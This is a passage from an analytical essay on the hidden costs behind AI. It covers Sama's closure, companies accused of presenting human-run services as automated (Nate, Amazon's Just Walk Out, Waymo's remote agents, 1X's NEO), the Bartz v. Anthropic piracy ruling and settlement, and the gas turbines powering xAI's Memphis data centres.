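In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was closing and selling its assets. He had seen a letter to its creditors attributing the closure to lawsuits. That explanation is probably true but incomplete. Lawyers are expensive, and the firm's reputation may have kept other clients away, but Sama had faced the Kenyan cases for years, and it closed seven months after losing the client behind a large part of its Nairobi business.

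### What exposure cost, and whose side the government took

Publicity did not help the OpenAI labellers, nor did it help the staff who lost their jobs when moderation ended in 2023 or when Meta left in 2026. None of these episodes led to a raise. This seems to support Zwolinski's warning about well-meaning outsiders.

But the clients, not the reporters, ended the contracts. Each time, a client could have paid for better conditions or left, and leaving cost it little because another company employed the workers. Treating the lost jobs as a natural result of publicity leaves out the company that made the decision, and critics of the industry already object to this kind of omission.

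Kinyua still thinks that naming companies is workers' most effective tactic, because "they really do not want bad publicity", but she gives no example of a raise that came from it. Fear of bad publicity can also make a client suddenly drop a contractor.

The redundant staff can take some comfort from the trial, in which people who had left Sama kept most of their gains. But those people left a few at a time, and 1,108 people looking for jobs in one city in the same month will have a harder time finding them.

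Kenya's government wants more of these jobs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links the emphasis on outsourcing to a broader plan to make digital work central to the country's growth. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government's desire for jobs has led it in effect to take Meta's side. The argument has some merit, and the workers who challenged the 2024 bill in court had said much the same. The witnesses the court summoned in April included people who had sworn statements for the occupational safety authorities, and whose accounts the moderators dispute. But the judges, who are also part of the Kenyan state, have repeatedly ruled against Meta on whether it has to answer the claims in Kenya.

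Kinyua, who accuses the president of giving away what the country could sell, describes a 2024 law under which workers can sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. A government could defend such a rule as a way to make clear who is responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, asked for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing because workers are left pursuing a contractor. By then the contractor was selling its assets. If the law works as Kinyua describes, a Sama worker with a good claim would have to join the queue of creditors.

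## Services sold as automatic that were run by people

Sama told its clients that people did the work, and made this a selling point. Other companies have sold a service as automatic while people did part or all of the work out of the customer's sight. This is ghost work in Gray and Suri's sense. If a company also presents its product as more automated or more reliant on AI than it is, the practice is called *AI washing*, a term modelled on "greenwashing", the word for false environmental claims.

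Some of these cases look like fraud, but using people to help run an automated service is not always a scandal. It depends on how much of the work they do and what the company told those who paid for the service.

### Nate and its "purchasing assistants"

Nate was a New York startup whose app promised to fill in online checkout forms for shoppers. A customer who liked a pair of trainers pressed one button, and software supposedly chose the size, entered the address and paid. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, described the app in a presentation to investors as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

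On 9 April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued Saniger for fraud. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, had been typing in the orders by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced criminal charges the same day in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that Saniger used hundreds of these workers, whom the company called "purchasing assistants", in a Philippine call centre.

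In February 2020 an investor's employee asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He answered that "success" ranged from 93 to 97 percent, and passed 99 percent on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC says people were completing virtually every order at the time. Five weeks later the investor put in $4 million.

The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a list of investors' email addresses so they could rush the investors' orders through. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees the figure was a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee wrote to him that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate finished raising about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

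A year later the technology news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. Nate could not complete its next round of fundraising and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts. *The First Real Test* (June 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the case as the first over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a conference was scheduled for 5 November.

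Prosecutors accept that Saniger bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have expected the software to work eventually. But he told investors that it already did. Honest startups also use people while their software isn't ready, but they tell their investors.

### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors record what a customer takes from the shelves, and Amazon charges her after she leaves. In September 2023 an Amazon executive compared the technology to "magic".

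The Information had reported four months earlier that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India were labelling video to train the system and double-checking some purchases. The story drew little attention until nearly a year later, when Amazon began removing the system from its large grocery shops, and it became less accurate as it spread. Quartz wrote that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site" and watched people as they shopped. The Information's reporter Theo Wayt objected to the distortion in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*.

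According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on the original report, Amazon's cashier-free system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's target was 20 to 50.

Amazon (2024) called the reports about its checkout system "erroneous". It said its staff labelled shopping data to improve the software, as staff do for most AI systems, and did not watch live video to produce receipts. This answers Quartz's report of live surveillance, but not The Information's report that staff checked purchases. An Amazon spokesperson also conceded that staff might validate "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software was unsure, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*.

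A small minority is hard to reconcile with 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, although the software may have improved between 2022 and 2024, and some sales may have needed several reviews. Amazon could have settled the question by publishing the current rate, but its reply gave no figure.

Shoppers got their groceries and a receipt, so this was not a fraud like the one Saniger is accused of. But people did a routine part of the work, and the advertising gave customers no reason to suspect it. In the same reply, Amazon told retailers that the system could cut their operating costs and let shops run without staff at night. Both claims may well be true for the retailer, since the people checking the purchases worked for Amazon in another country.

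Amazon continued to offer Just Walk Out after the publicity. The system was in more than 140 shops owned by other companies in 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Just Walk Out just walks out new use cases* (2025) describes Amazon still extending it in December 2025.

### Remote staff behind robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, describes its cars as fully autonomous. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, it revealed that some of the people who help the cars are in the Philippines. That month the Democratic senator Edward Markey had asked seven self-driving companies about such staff, and his office published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which found that the public had known very little about them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) pointed out that the company had described the practice in 2024. That disclosed the staff's existence,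 but few passengers read the company's blog.

In their replies to Markey, the companies say that remote staff advise the vehicles but do not drive them. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote specialists who assist Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that a car asks for help when a situation is ambiguous. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, or check whether the last passenger left a mess. McNamara wrote that the car can reject the advice, and that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the situation before the agent answers.

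Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, where it supervises them through outside firms. Its 3,000 cars provide 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if none of them is ever idle. If Waymo's figures are right, these agents can't be secretly driving the cars.

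Even if people rarely step in on average, they could still be doing so at the moments that matter most. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. Markey asked all seven companies how often people step in, and none would say. Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

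As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. They are all Tesla employees in the United States.

Waymo discloses that people advise its cars when the cars request help, but passengers cannot judge how much the cars depend on this advice without knowing how often it is given.

### A housekeeping robot with a person inside the camera

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. Its website showed the robot vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher. DroneXL (2025) reported that at the launch all of NEO's chores still required a remote operator, who watched the customer's home through the robot's cameras. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, was open about this with the Wall Street Journal's reporter.

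The Robot Report explained that owners would be able to book an operator for any chore NEO had not learned, and that the operator's movements would help to teach the robot. Buyers who read the terms would therefore know that a stranger might see inside their homes, whereas the people filmed by Meta's glasses did not know that strangers might see them. 1X also promised to blur faces and let owners mark rooms as off limits.

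1X openly uses people to stand in for NEO's software until it improves, so buyers most need to know how long that will take. The company has since announced that NEO is starting to learn on its own. But in 2026 OODAloop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without people in the first deliveries, which it planned for the end of the year.

An opinion article in The Robot Report suggested that 1X should instead sell the robot as a way for people to work remotely. A customer might reasonably pay for a cleaner who works through a machine. 1X would then have to tell customers who the cleaner is, and investors might value the company as a cleaning agency with high equipment costs.

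### What a company gains

Companies that present human work as automatic often gain most when raising money. Software can serve ten times as many customers at little extra cost, but a call centre needs roughly ten times as many people to do the same. The SEC argues that Nate's claims about neural networks mattered to investors because they indicated how "scalable" the technology was.

Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, blame pressure from venture capitalists for much of this behaviour. They describe workers in Madagascar who watch security footage day and night for cameras sold as "smart". They also cite an investment firm that found no evidence of AI use in 40 percent of 2,830 European startups described as AI companies. This is good evidence of AI washing but not of hidden workers, because many of those startups may have been running ordinary software.

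A company can also charge for automation while paying for cheap labour. The Berlin group SUPERRR Lab, in EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), mentions people in the Philippines who control robots in Japanese grocery shops. It argues that in some places employing people costs less than developing full automation. It repeats the inaccurate version of the Amazon story, in which workers in India entered items as cashiers would, but its point about cost doesn't depend on that story.

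The Japanese robots also show how a company can avoid the duties of a local employer. Someone who stacks shelves in Tokyo is entitled to the Japanese minimum wage. A robot lets a company hire someone in Manila to do the same work, and she needs neither a visa nor a Japanese contract.

### Human backup as safe engineering

Companies reply that a machine which asks for help when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses. This is a good argument for robotaxis. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. If 70 people on call contribute to that, nobody should want Waymo to dismiss them just to strengthen its claim of autonomy. Having people on call also does not necessarily make the word "automatic" wrong, since people use it for lifts, which have emergency telephones.

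The argument justifies having the staff, but not keeping secret how often they are needed. Saniger also made this argument after the 2022 article, when, according to Quinn Emanuel, he said that Nate used humans only for tasks such as payment risk, training and a few "edge cases". Without knowing how often staff step in, an outsider can't distinguish a robotaxi company with a small support team from a shopping app with a call centre. Both companies kept that rate secret and gave the same reason for doing so.

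Rivals could learn something from the figures, as Waymo says. A regulator could deal with this by collecting them in confidence or publishing them a year late.

### How American authorities have punished AI washing

The SEC has treated false claims about AI as a familiar kind of fraud. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they did not have. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty to criminal charges after inventing results for its AI fraud detector, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

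None of those cases was about hidden workers. The case of Presto, which sold automated voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, was more like Nate's. TechSpot noted, in its coverage of Waymo's staff in the Philippines, that remote workers there had overseen most of Presto's orders. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 without a fine and charged Saniger three months later. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) call the actions against him the first AI-washing enforcement cases of the new Trump administration.

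In 2021 Markey and another senator asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising to the public, to investigate how Tesla marketed its driver assistance. Tesla sells the system as "Full Self-Driving", although a person must supervise it constantly. In 2024 the commission reached a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer".

All these actions concern false or unsupported statements. A company faces much less risk of such action if it says nothing about its reviewers, or mentions them on a page that few customers read.

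### Whether the workers count

The acting US attorney, Matthew Podolsky, said when announcing the charges against Saniger that such deception victimises investors, takes capital from legitimate startups and holds back AI. The purchasing assistants appear in both cases only as evidence that the app did not work. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors said what Nate paid the assistants or what happened to them when it closed. The SEC wants Saniger to give up his gains and pay a penalty, and wants to stop him running a public company.

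The omission is defensible, because securities law is meant to protect investors and nobody has alleged that Nate cheated its contractors. But Markey's inquiry had no such limit, and he did not ask what the remote staff earn in any of his 14 questions to the self-driving companies. He asked about shift lengths and fatigue because a tired operator is a danger on the road. Aurora volunteered that its specialists receive bonuses and shares, while Waymo did not mention its agents' pay. Markey's office thinks remote staff should generally hold American driving licences, a rule that would probably end the jobs in the Philippines.

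Uma Rani and Rishabh Kumar Dhir of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, use the term "deceptive AI" for businesses that sell systems as automated while relying on people to run them. *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* gives the example of virtual assistants that are supposed to schedule meetings, when a person may be doing it. An ILO survey found that people who do small online tasks in developing countries earned a median of about $2 an hour. They had little social protection, and software could reject their work without explanation or appeal.

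The survey covers such workers generally, so the $2 figure may not apply to people who impersonate software. Rani and Dhir also discuss people who label training data alongside hidden operators, although a company does not deceive anyone just by labelling data. They want workers to negotiate directly with employers and governments, which is harder for a purchasing assistant whose company denies that she is needed.

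The money Nate raised by concealing its workers also paid their wages. If investors had known in 2020 that people completed the orders, most would probably have kept their money, and the call centre would have closed sooner or never opened. Honest advertising would have protected the investors, but the workers would have needed another employer, or customers willing to pay for a person to do their shopping.

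## Books and web text described as publicly available data

Unlike the workers who typed Nate's orders, most of the people whose writing was used to train a chatbot never knew they had contributed to one. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, takes trillions of words, and developers tend to describe this text by how easy it was to get. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in 2024 that it had trained Claude 3 partly on "publicly available information on the Internet". OpenAI describes its sources in much the same way.

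The phrase "publicly available data" is accurate about access, but it leaves open whether the author agreed. It also sounds much like "public domain", the legal term for works in which nobody holds copyright. A recipe blog and a pirated copy of a new novel can both be publicly available, though both are usually under copyright.

The word "learning" causes a similar difficulty. Engineers had used the term "machine learning" for decades before anybody sued over it, so they did not choose it to avoid paying royalties. But nobody needs a licence to learn, so the word helps AI companies in court.

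### From a pirate library to a training run

Outsiders know how one company, Anthropic, got its books because three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued it in August 2024 and could demand its internal documents. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a much larger pirate library. A year later the company added two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. The company knew that all these books were pirated. It could have bought them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

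The LibGen files were complete books, although people at Anthropic sometimes called them data. They came with a catalogue of titles, authors and ISBNs, so the company had a list of many of the writers whose work it had taken. Anthropic put the files in a central "research library", where engineers could browse by language, subject or the author's fame. The engineers then copied the portions they thought best into mixtures of training text, and compared how the models changed when they used more, fewer or different books. At least two portions of LibGen went into training.

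For each book they chose, the engineers made another working copy, then a cleaned one without headers and page numbers. Software cut the cleaned text into short pieces and replaced each piece with a number, and the training process copied those numbers repeatedly. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made. The authors argued that the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that they were right. Filters on Claude kept any copied text from reaching users.

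Anthropic valued these books because it wanted Claude to produce "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". Alsup noted that the company could, for example, have paid staff writers to produce good examples instead, but this would have cost more. The books therefore replaced labour that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay for.

For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, though it kept the files. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. He sent publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

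### What the judge allowed

The American rule of fair use permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A purpose very different from the original's, which lawyers call transformative, counts strongly in the copier's favour.

Alsup treated Anthropic's copies as several separate uses. He ruled in June 2025 that some were lawful and some were not.

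| What Anthropic did | Ruling | What the books' owners received |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books in order to train models | Fair use | Nothing |
| Scanned printed books it had bought | Fair use, because one digital copy replaced one paper copy | Nothing for the scan, and nothing from second-hand sales |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair use | A settlement, for some of them |
| Made other copies from the library, for uses besides training | Undecided | Nothing |

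Anthropic had argued that acquiring the pirated files was a step towards training, so it should be lawful because the training was. Alsup disagreed, partly because the company had kept books it never meant to train on. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a researcher can't just take any textbook she wants.

That left a trial over the pirated library. The law sets damages of at least $750 a book, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For the 482,460 books the case eventually covered, damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

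### Who gets the $1.5 billion

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in fees and $2.6 million in expenses, set aside $18.2 million for administration and gave the three authors $15,000 each. That leaves about $1,377.5 million. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books by April, so each claimed book should receive about $3,127.

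The payments so far agree with this. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first instalment went out in the last week of November and came to $2,203.56 a book, or about 70 percent of the award. The full award would then be about $3,148, and interest on the fund may explain the small difference. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment of $450 million. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the company's stock market listing in November made this payment due within 30 days.

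By default, an author and her publisher split the Anthropic settlement's award for a book equally, so the author gets about $1,560. A self-published author keeps the full award. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the publisher Bloomsbury's share at $21 million for 14,087 titles, or roughly $1,490 each. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates that the lawyers' fees come to about $2,953 an hour, which is nearly the full award for one book.

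Nobody will be paid for most of the seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates (Bartz's novel *The Herd* appeared five times), so the number of unpaid titles is much smaller, but nobody has published it. To qualify for payment, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Writers outside the United States often have no reason to register there. Eight Italian publishing houses and others asked the court to widen the list of eligible books, but it refused.

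The list also covers only LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. By Alsup's count, Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appeared only in Books3, so one of the three plaintiffs seems to have had a book that the settlement does not cover.

Owners of books left off the list can still sue, but owners of listed books who neither claimed nor withdrew in time have given up the right to sue over past copying. The Authors Guild points out that an author still gets her share if her publisher claimed. Other claims are held up by disputes. Shelley Powers, a technical writer, complained in November that a dispute over one of her books arose only from a confusion over names, and that the records in another dispute spell one person's name four ways (Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*).

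The Anthropic settlement pays only copyright owners, and only for the piracy of their books. People who wrote web pages get nothing, because the case was not about them. A ghostwriter who signed away her rights also gets nothing, even if she wrote every word of a listed book. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought a second-hand copy of each book in 2021.

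It is still unclear which models the pirated books helped to train. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic used them to train Claude. Anthropic has told the court that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on portions of both. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic never released those models commercially. But its assurance does not mention Books3. During the case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what had gone into its models, then took it back.

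### Whether training resembles reading

Alsup gave the best-known statement of the argument that training resembles reading. He reasoned that everyone reads and then writes, and that although people may have to pay to get a book, it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own work. For example, a crime writer who learned from Agatha Christie how to hide a clue owes her estate nothing. On this view, a model does what every writer does, and the authors' complaint that it will produce competing books is like complaining that schools teach children to write well.

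Part of this is clearly right. Copyright protects an author's sentences but not her ideas, her facts or her way of building suspense, and most novelists would suffer if it protected those too. A company that trains on her books takes a lot of this unprotected material. The comparison with a human reader also counts against piracy, since a reader has to buy the book or borrow it from someone who did, and Alsup applied that requirement to Anthropic as well.

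The copying is harder to fit into the comparison between training and reading. Reading a novel produces no copies, while training on one produces more than Anthropic could count. Readers also forget most of the words, whereas one of the plaintiffs' exhibits includes a remark that Anthropic's models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Defenders of the training can reply that nobody outside the company ever read these copies, and that American courts let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool. These are serious arguments about fair use, but they would be just as strong if training were nothing like reading.

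AI training also differs from human reading in scale. A person reading a book a week would need almost 3,800 years to read Books3 alone. Copyright lets authors earn a living partly because each reader wants their own copy, and because someone who learns to write from their books can produce perhaps one competing book a year. An AI company can buy one copy to serve all its customers, and each of them can ask for a competing book on any day.

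Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court made this objection two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case over pirated books. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because teaching them does not create a product that lets one person produce countless rival works. He suspected that such competition would make training unlawful in many cases. He ruled for Meta anyway, because the writers suing it had offered almost no evidence that their sales had suffered. The two judges disagreed on whether copyright protects writers against competing works that copy none of their sentences, and because Bartz's case was settled, no higher court will use it to decide the question.

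The word "learning" also obscures who benefits. A novelist who reads widely earns money from what she picked up, but when a model is trained on books, the money goes to the company that owns it. In Anthropic's case, that was already over $1 billion a year when Alsup ruled. The comparison with reading is a good reason not to let authors own a style, but a much weaker reason for a company to pay them nothing.

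Anthropic also argued that finding and bargaining with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth. The settlement's administrator delivered notices to owners of 99.5 percent of the listed books and expected to spend about $15 million in total, or $31 a book. Licensing would cost more, since owners could refuse or haggle, and these books were easier to trace because they had registrations and ISBNs. Even so, at $31 a book, the cost of finding authors can't be the main obstacle to paying them.

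### Data as labour, data as colony

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and four economists, including Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and Glen Weyl, proposed treating data as the work of the people who produce it, whether or not they hold any copyright. They argued that technology companies instead treat data as capital, a by-product of people's lives that belongs to whoever gathers it. Because users hand over data in exchange for free services, they don't learn which of it is valuable and have no reason to make it better. The few very large companies that collect it have little reason to start paying. Lanier and the economists hoped that rival buyers, unions of data producers and governments could change this, and that the payments might make up for some of the wages people lose to automation.

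The best objection to the proposal is that any one person's data is worth almost nothing. If Anthropic had divided $1.5 billion among 100 million people who had written something online, each would have received $15. Anthropic made a similar argument to Alsup, that one missing book was too small a loss to matter. But one docker's labour is also a small part of a port's, and dockers get paid because they can stop work together. Individual payments for data would be tiny unless producers bargained as a group, which is why the proposal included unions.

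The writers would also need the right to bargain. When the discussion site Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, the fee went to Reddit, not to the users.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue more broadly that companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, much as European empires appropriated land. They call this *data colonialism*. Empires often declared land empty or unused before taking it, and Couldry and Mejias think companies do the same when they treat data as a raw material that is there for the taking. The phrase "publicly available data" fits their argument well. They mean the comparison as more than a metaphor, and argue that appropriating data prepares the way for a new form of capitalism, as appropriating land did.

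An obvious objection to the comparison with colonialism is that colonial powers killed and enslaved people and drove families off their land, while Bartz still has her novels after Anthropic copied them. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing colonialism's economic role, not its violence. That is a fair reply, but without the violence and the loss, the comparison mainly establishes that powerful companies take valuable things without asking, which Alsup's ruling on the pirated library already shows. The victims also differ, since much of the text came from Americans and Europeans. The comparison fits the labellers in Nairobi or Venezuela better, because there poor countries did supply cheap labour to rich ones.

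### The law in America, Britain and the European Union

US courts are still deciding the matter case by case. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. The settlement covers only what Anthropic did before 25 August 2025 and leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude writes. Authors Alliance notes that others, including the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*, have already filed their own suits.

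A British lawsuit over AI training settled less than people expected. Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that the model was itself an illegal copy, because the model does not store the photographs. By that reasoning, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. The government had meanwhile proposed to allow training on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. After musicians and writers protested, it gave up its preference for that plan in March 2026 without choosing another.

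A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich reached nearly the opposite view of what a model contains, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying them. Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it, unless the owner has reserved the rights. For online material, that reservation must be machine-readable. Pirated books would fail the lawful access condition. The opt-out is a problem for bloggers, who have to know that it exists and how to mark their sites.

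The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, developers name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they copied from, measured by the amount of content. They describe the rest in general terms, including licensed data and data from users.

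The template does not require companies to list the titles of individual works or say what anyone received for the material. A novelist therefore can't use a summary to find out whether a company trained on her novel, and the owner of a small website probably won't find her domain. The Commission had to balance authors' interests against trade secrets, and a list of every web page would be too long for anyone to read. But a usable list of books is possible, since the lawsuit against Anthropic produced a searchable one with 482,460 entries.

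### Material that was never public

Developers have also begun to buy text that is not publicly available. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that AI laboratories were acquiring the workplace records of failed companies. Such a sale can be lawful, since an employer usually owns what its staff write at work, and whoever winds up a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors. But the staff wrote those messages to do their jobs, and the money goes to the creditors, so developers can pay for data without paying the people who produced it.

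Getty's bankruptcy shows that AI can also get too much of the blame. Getty announced a prearranged bankruptcy in October 2026, and the headline of Techweez's *Getty Images Files for Bankruptcy as AI Disrupts Stock Photography* (2026) points to image generators as the cause. Image generators do compete with Getty's stock pictures, but Getty also owed about $2.1 billion. It had spent more than $100 million pursuing a merger with its rival Shutterstock, which it abandoned when the British competition regulator demanded the sale of Shutterstock's news photography business. In September it skipped an interest payment although it had the cash, which gave it leverage over its lenders. It expects to leave bankruptcy by the end of the year as a private company, with new money from the Getty family and Koch's investment arm.

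## The cloud and the power supply of a data centre in Memphis

Network engineers used to draw a cloud on their diagrams to represent equipment that somebody else ran and they did not need to show. Companies later began selling "cloud" computing, and the word helps make AI seem immaterial. It is a reasonable description for customers, who have no reason to care which building handles their questions, but it is less useful to the people who live next to that building.

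Energy figures for single queries also make computing seem weightless. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Google soon estimated that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours and five drops of water. Both figures may well be right, but neither includes training the model, and Google's water figure leaves out the water that power stations use. That summer, OpenAI said ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's rate, those prompts would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year.

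Colossus 2, a data centre on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX took over in February 2026 and renamed SpaceXAI. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its computers could draw about 946 megawatts, more than those of any other AI data centre in operation. Running continuously, they would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. Kenya, with more than 50 million people, generates roughly 14 terawatt-hours a year. TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* equates 150 megawatts with 80,000 households. At that rate, the power for Colossus 2's computers could supply about 500,000 homes, around twice as many as Memphis has.

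Using 8.3 terawatt-hours at Altman's rate would take 67 billion queries a day, or eight for every person alive. Grok, xAI's chatbot, gets far fewer, so much of the electricity must go to training models and to jobs much longer than a short question. An average per query doesn't show either use.

### A power station on trailers

xAI's first Colossus data centre opened in September 2024 in a disused Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, a few months after a surprise announcement by the local chamber of commerce. xAI had signed confidentiality agreements with the parties it needed, including the city's utility, and one council member told TIME that she heard about the project on the news. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia called the speed of construction "superhuman".

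The electricity grid was slower. That August the utility could offer 50 megawatts, a third of what xAI wanted. xAI brought in 35 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, and ran them without air permits. *How come I can't breathe?* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none had the pollution controls that federal rules usually require. In April 2025 the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were in use. Environmental campaigners took thermal images that showed heat coming from 33.

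Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The nearest neighbourhood, Boxtown, began as a settlement of freed slaves and now has a median income of $37,000. It has been surrounded by heavy industry, including an oil refinery, for decades. TIME cites a 2013 study that put the cancer rate in southwest Memphis at four times the national average, and South Memphis leads Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. These problems predate xAI, so they can't be blamed on the turbines, but they show how vulnerable the residents already were.

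xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. According to its complaint, an xAI executive emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan on 25 July 2025, the regulator replied four days later that the turbines would need no permit, and the first three were on site on 1 August. DeSoto County News reported that the regulator required no permit because each turbine counted as "mobile", since it would stay on a flatbed trailer, and as temporary, since it would leave within 12 months.

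Federal rules define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle "for portability". The Southaven turbines stood on concrete pads.

A permit for a large new source of pollution requires public notice, a chance to comment and the best available controls. An official removed all three requirements with a letter classifying the data centre's turbines as "mobile", and residents had no hearing at which to object. That classification did more than the word "cloud" to keep the power station out of politics. It was depoliticisation in the strict sense, carried out through a legal category that few people outside the trade had heard of.

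The exemption also made the turbines hard to count. The complaint listed 27. In July 2026, emails from the regulator revealed 59, twice the number the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By August there were 69.

### What the air measurements found

The evidence about the first site is mixed. The city hired a laboratory to test the air at three places on two days in June 2025. MLK50 (2025), a Memphis news site, pointed out that the city's news release called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring". At one location, technicians had tied the equipment to a pole under a building's overhang, according to the City of Memphis's *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025). They did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, although the area regularly exceeds the federal limit for it.

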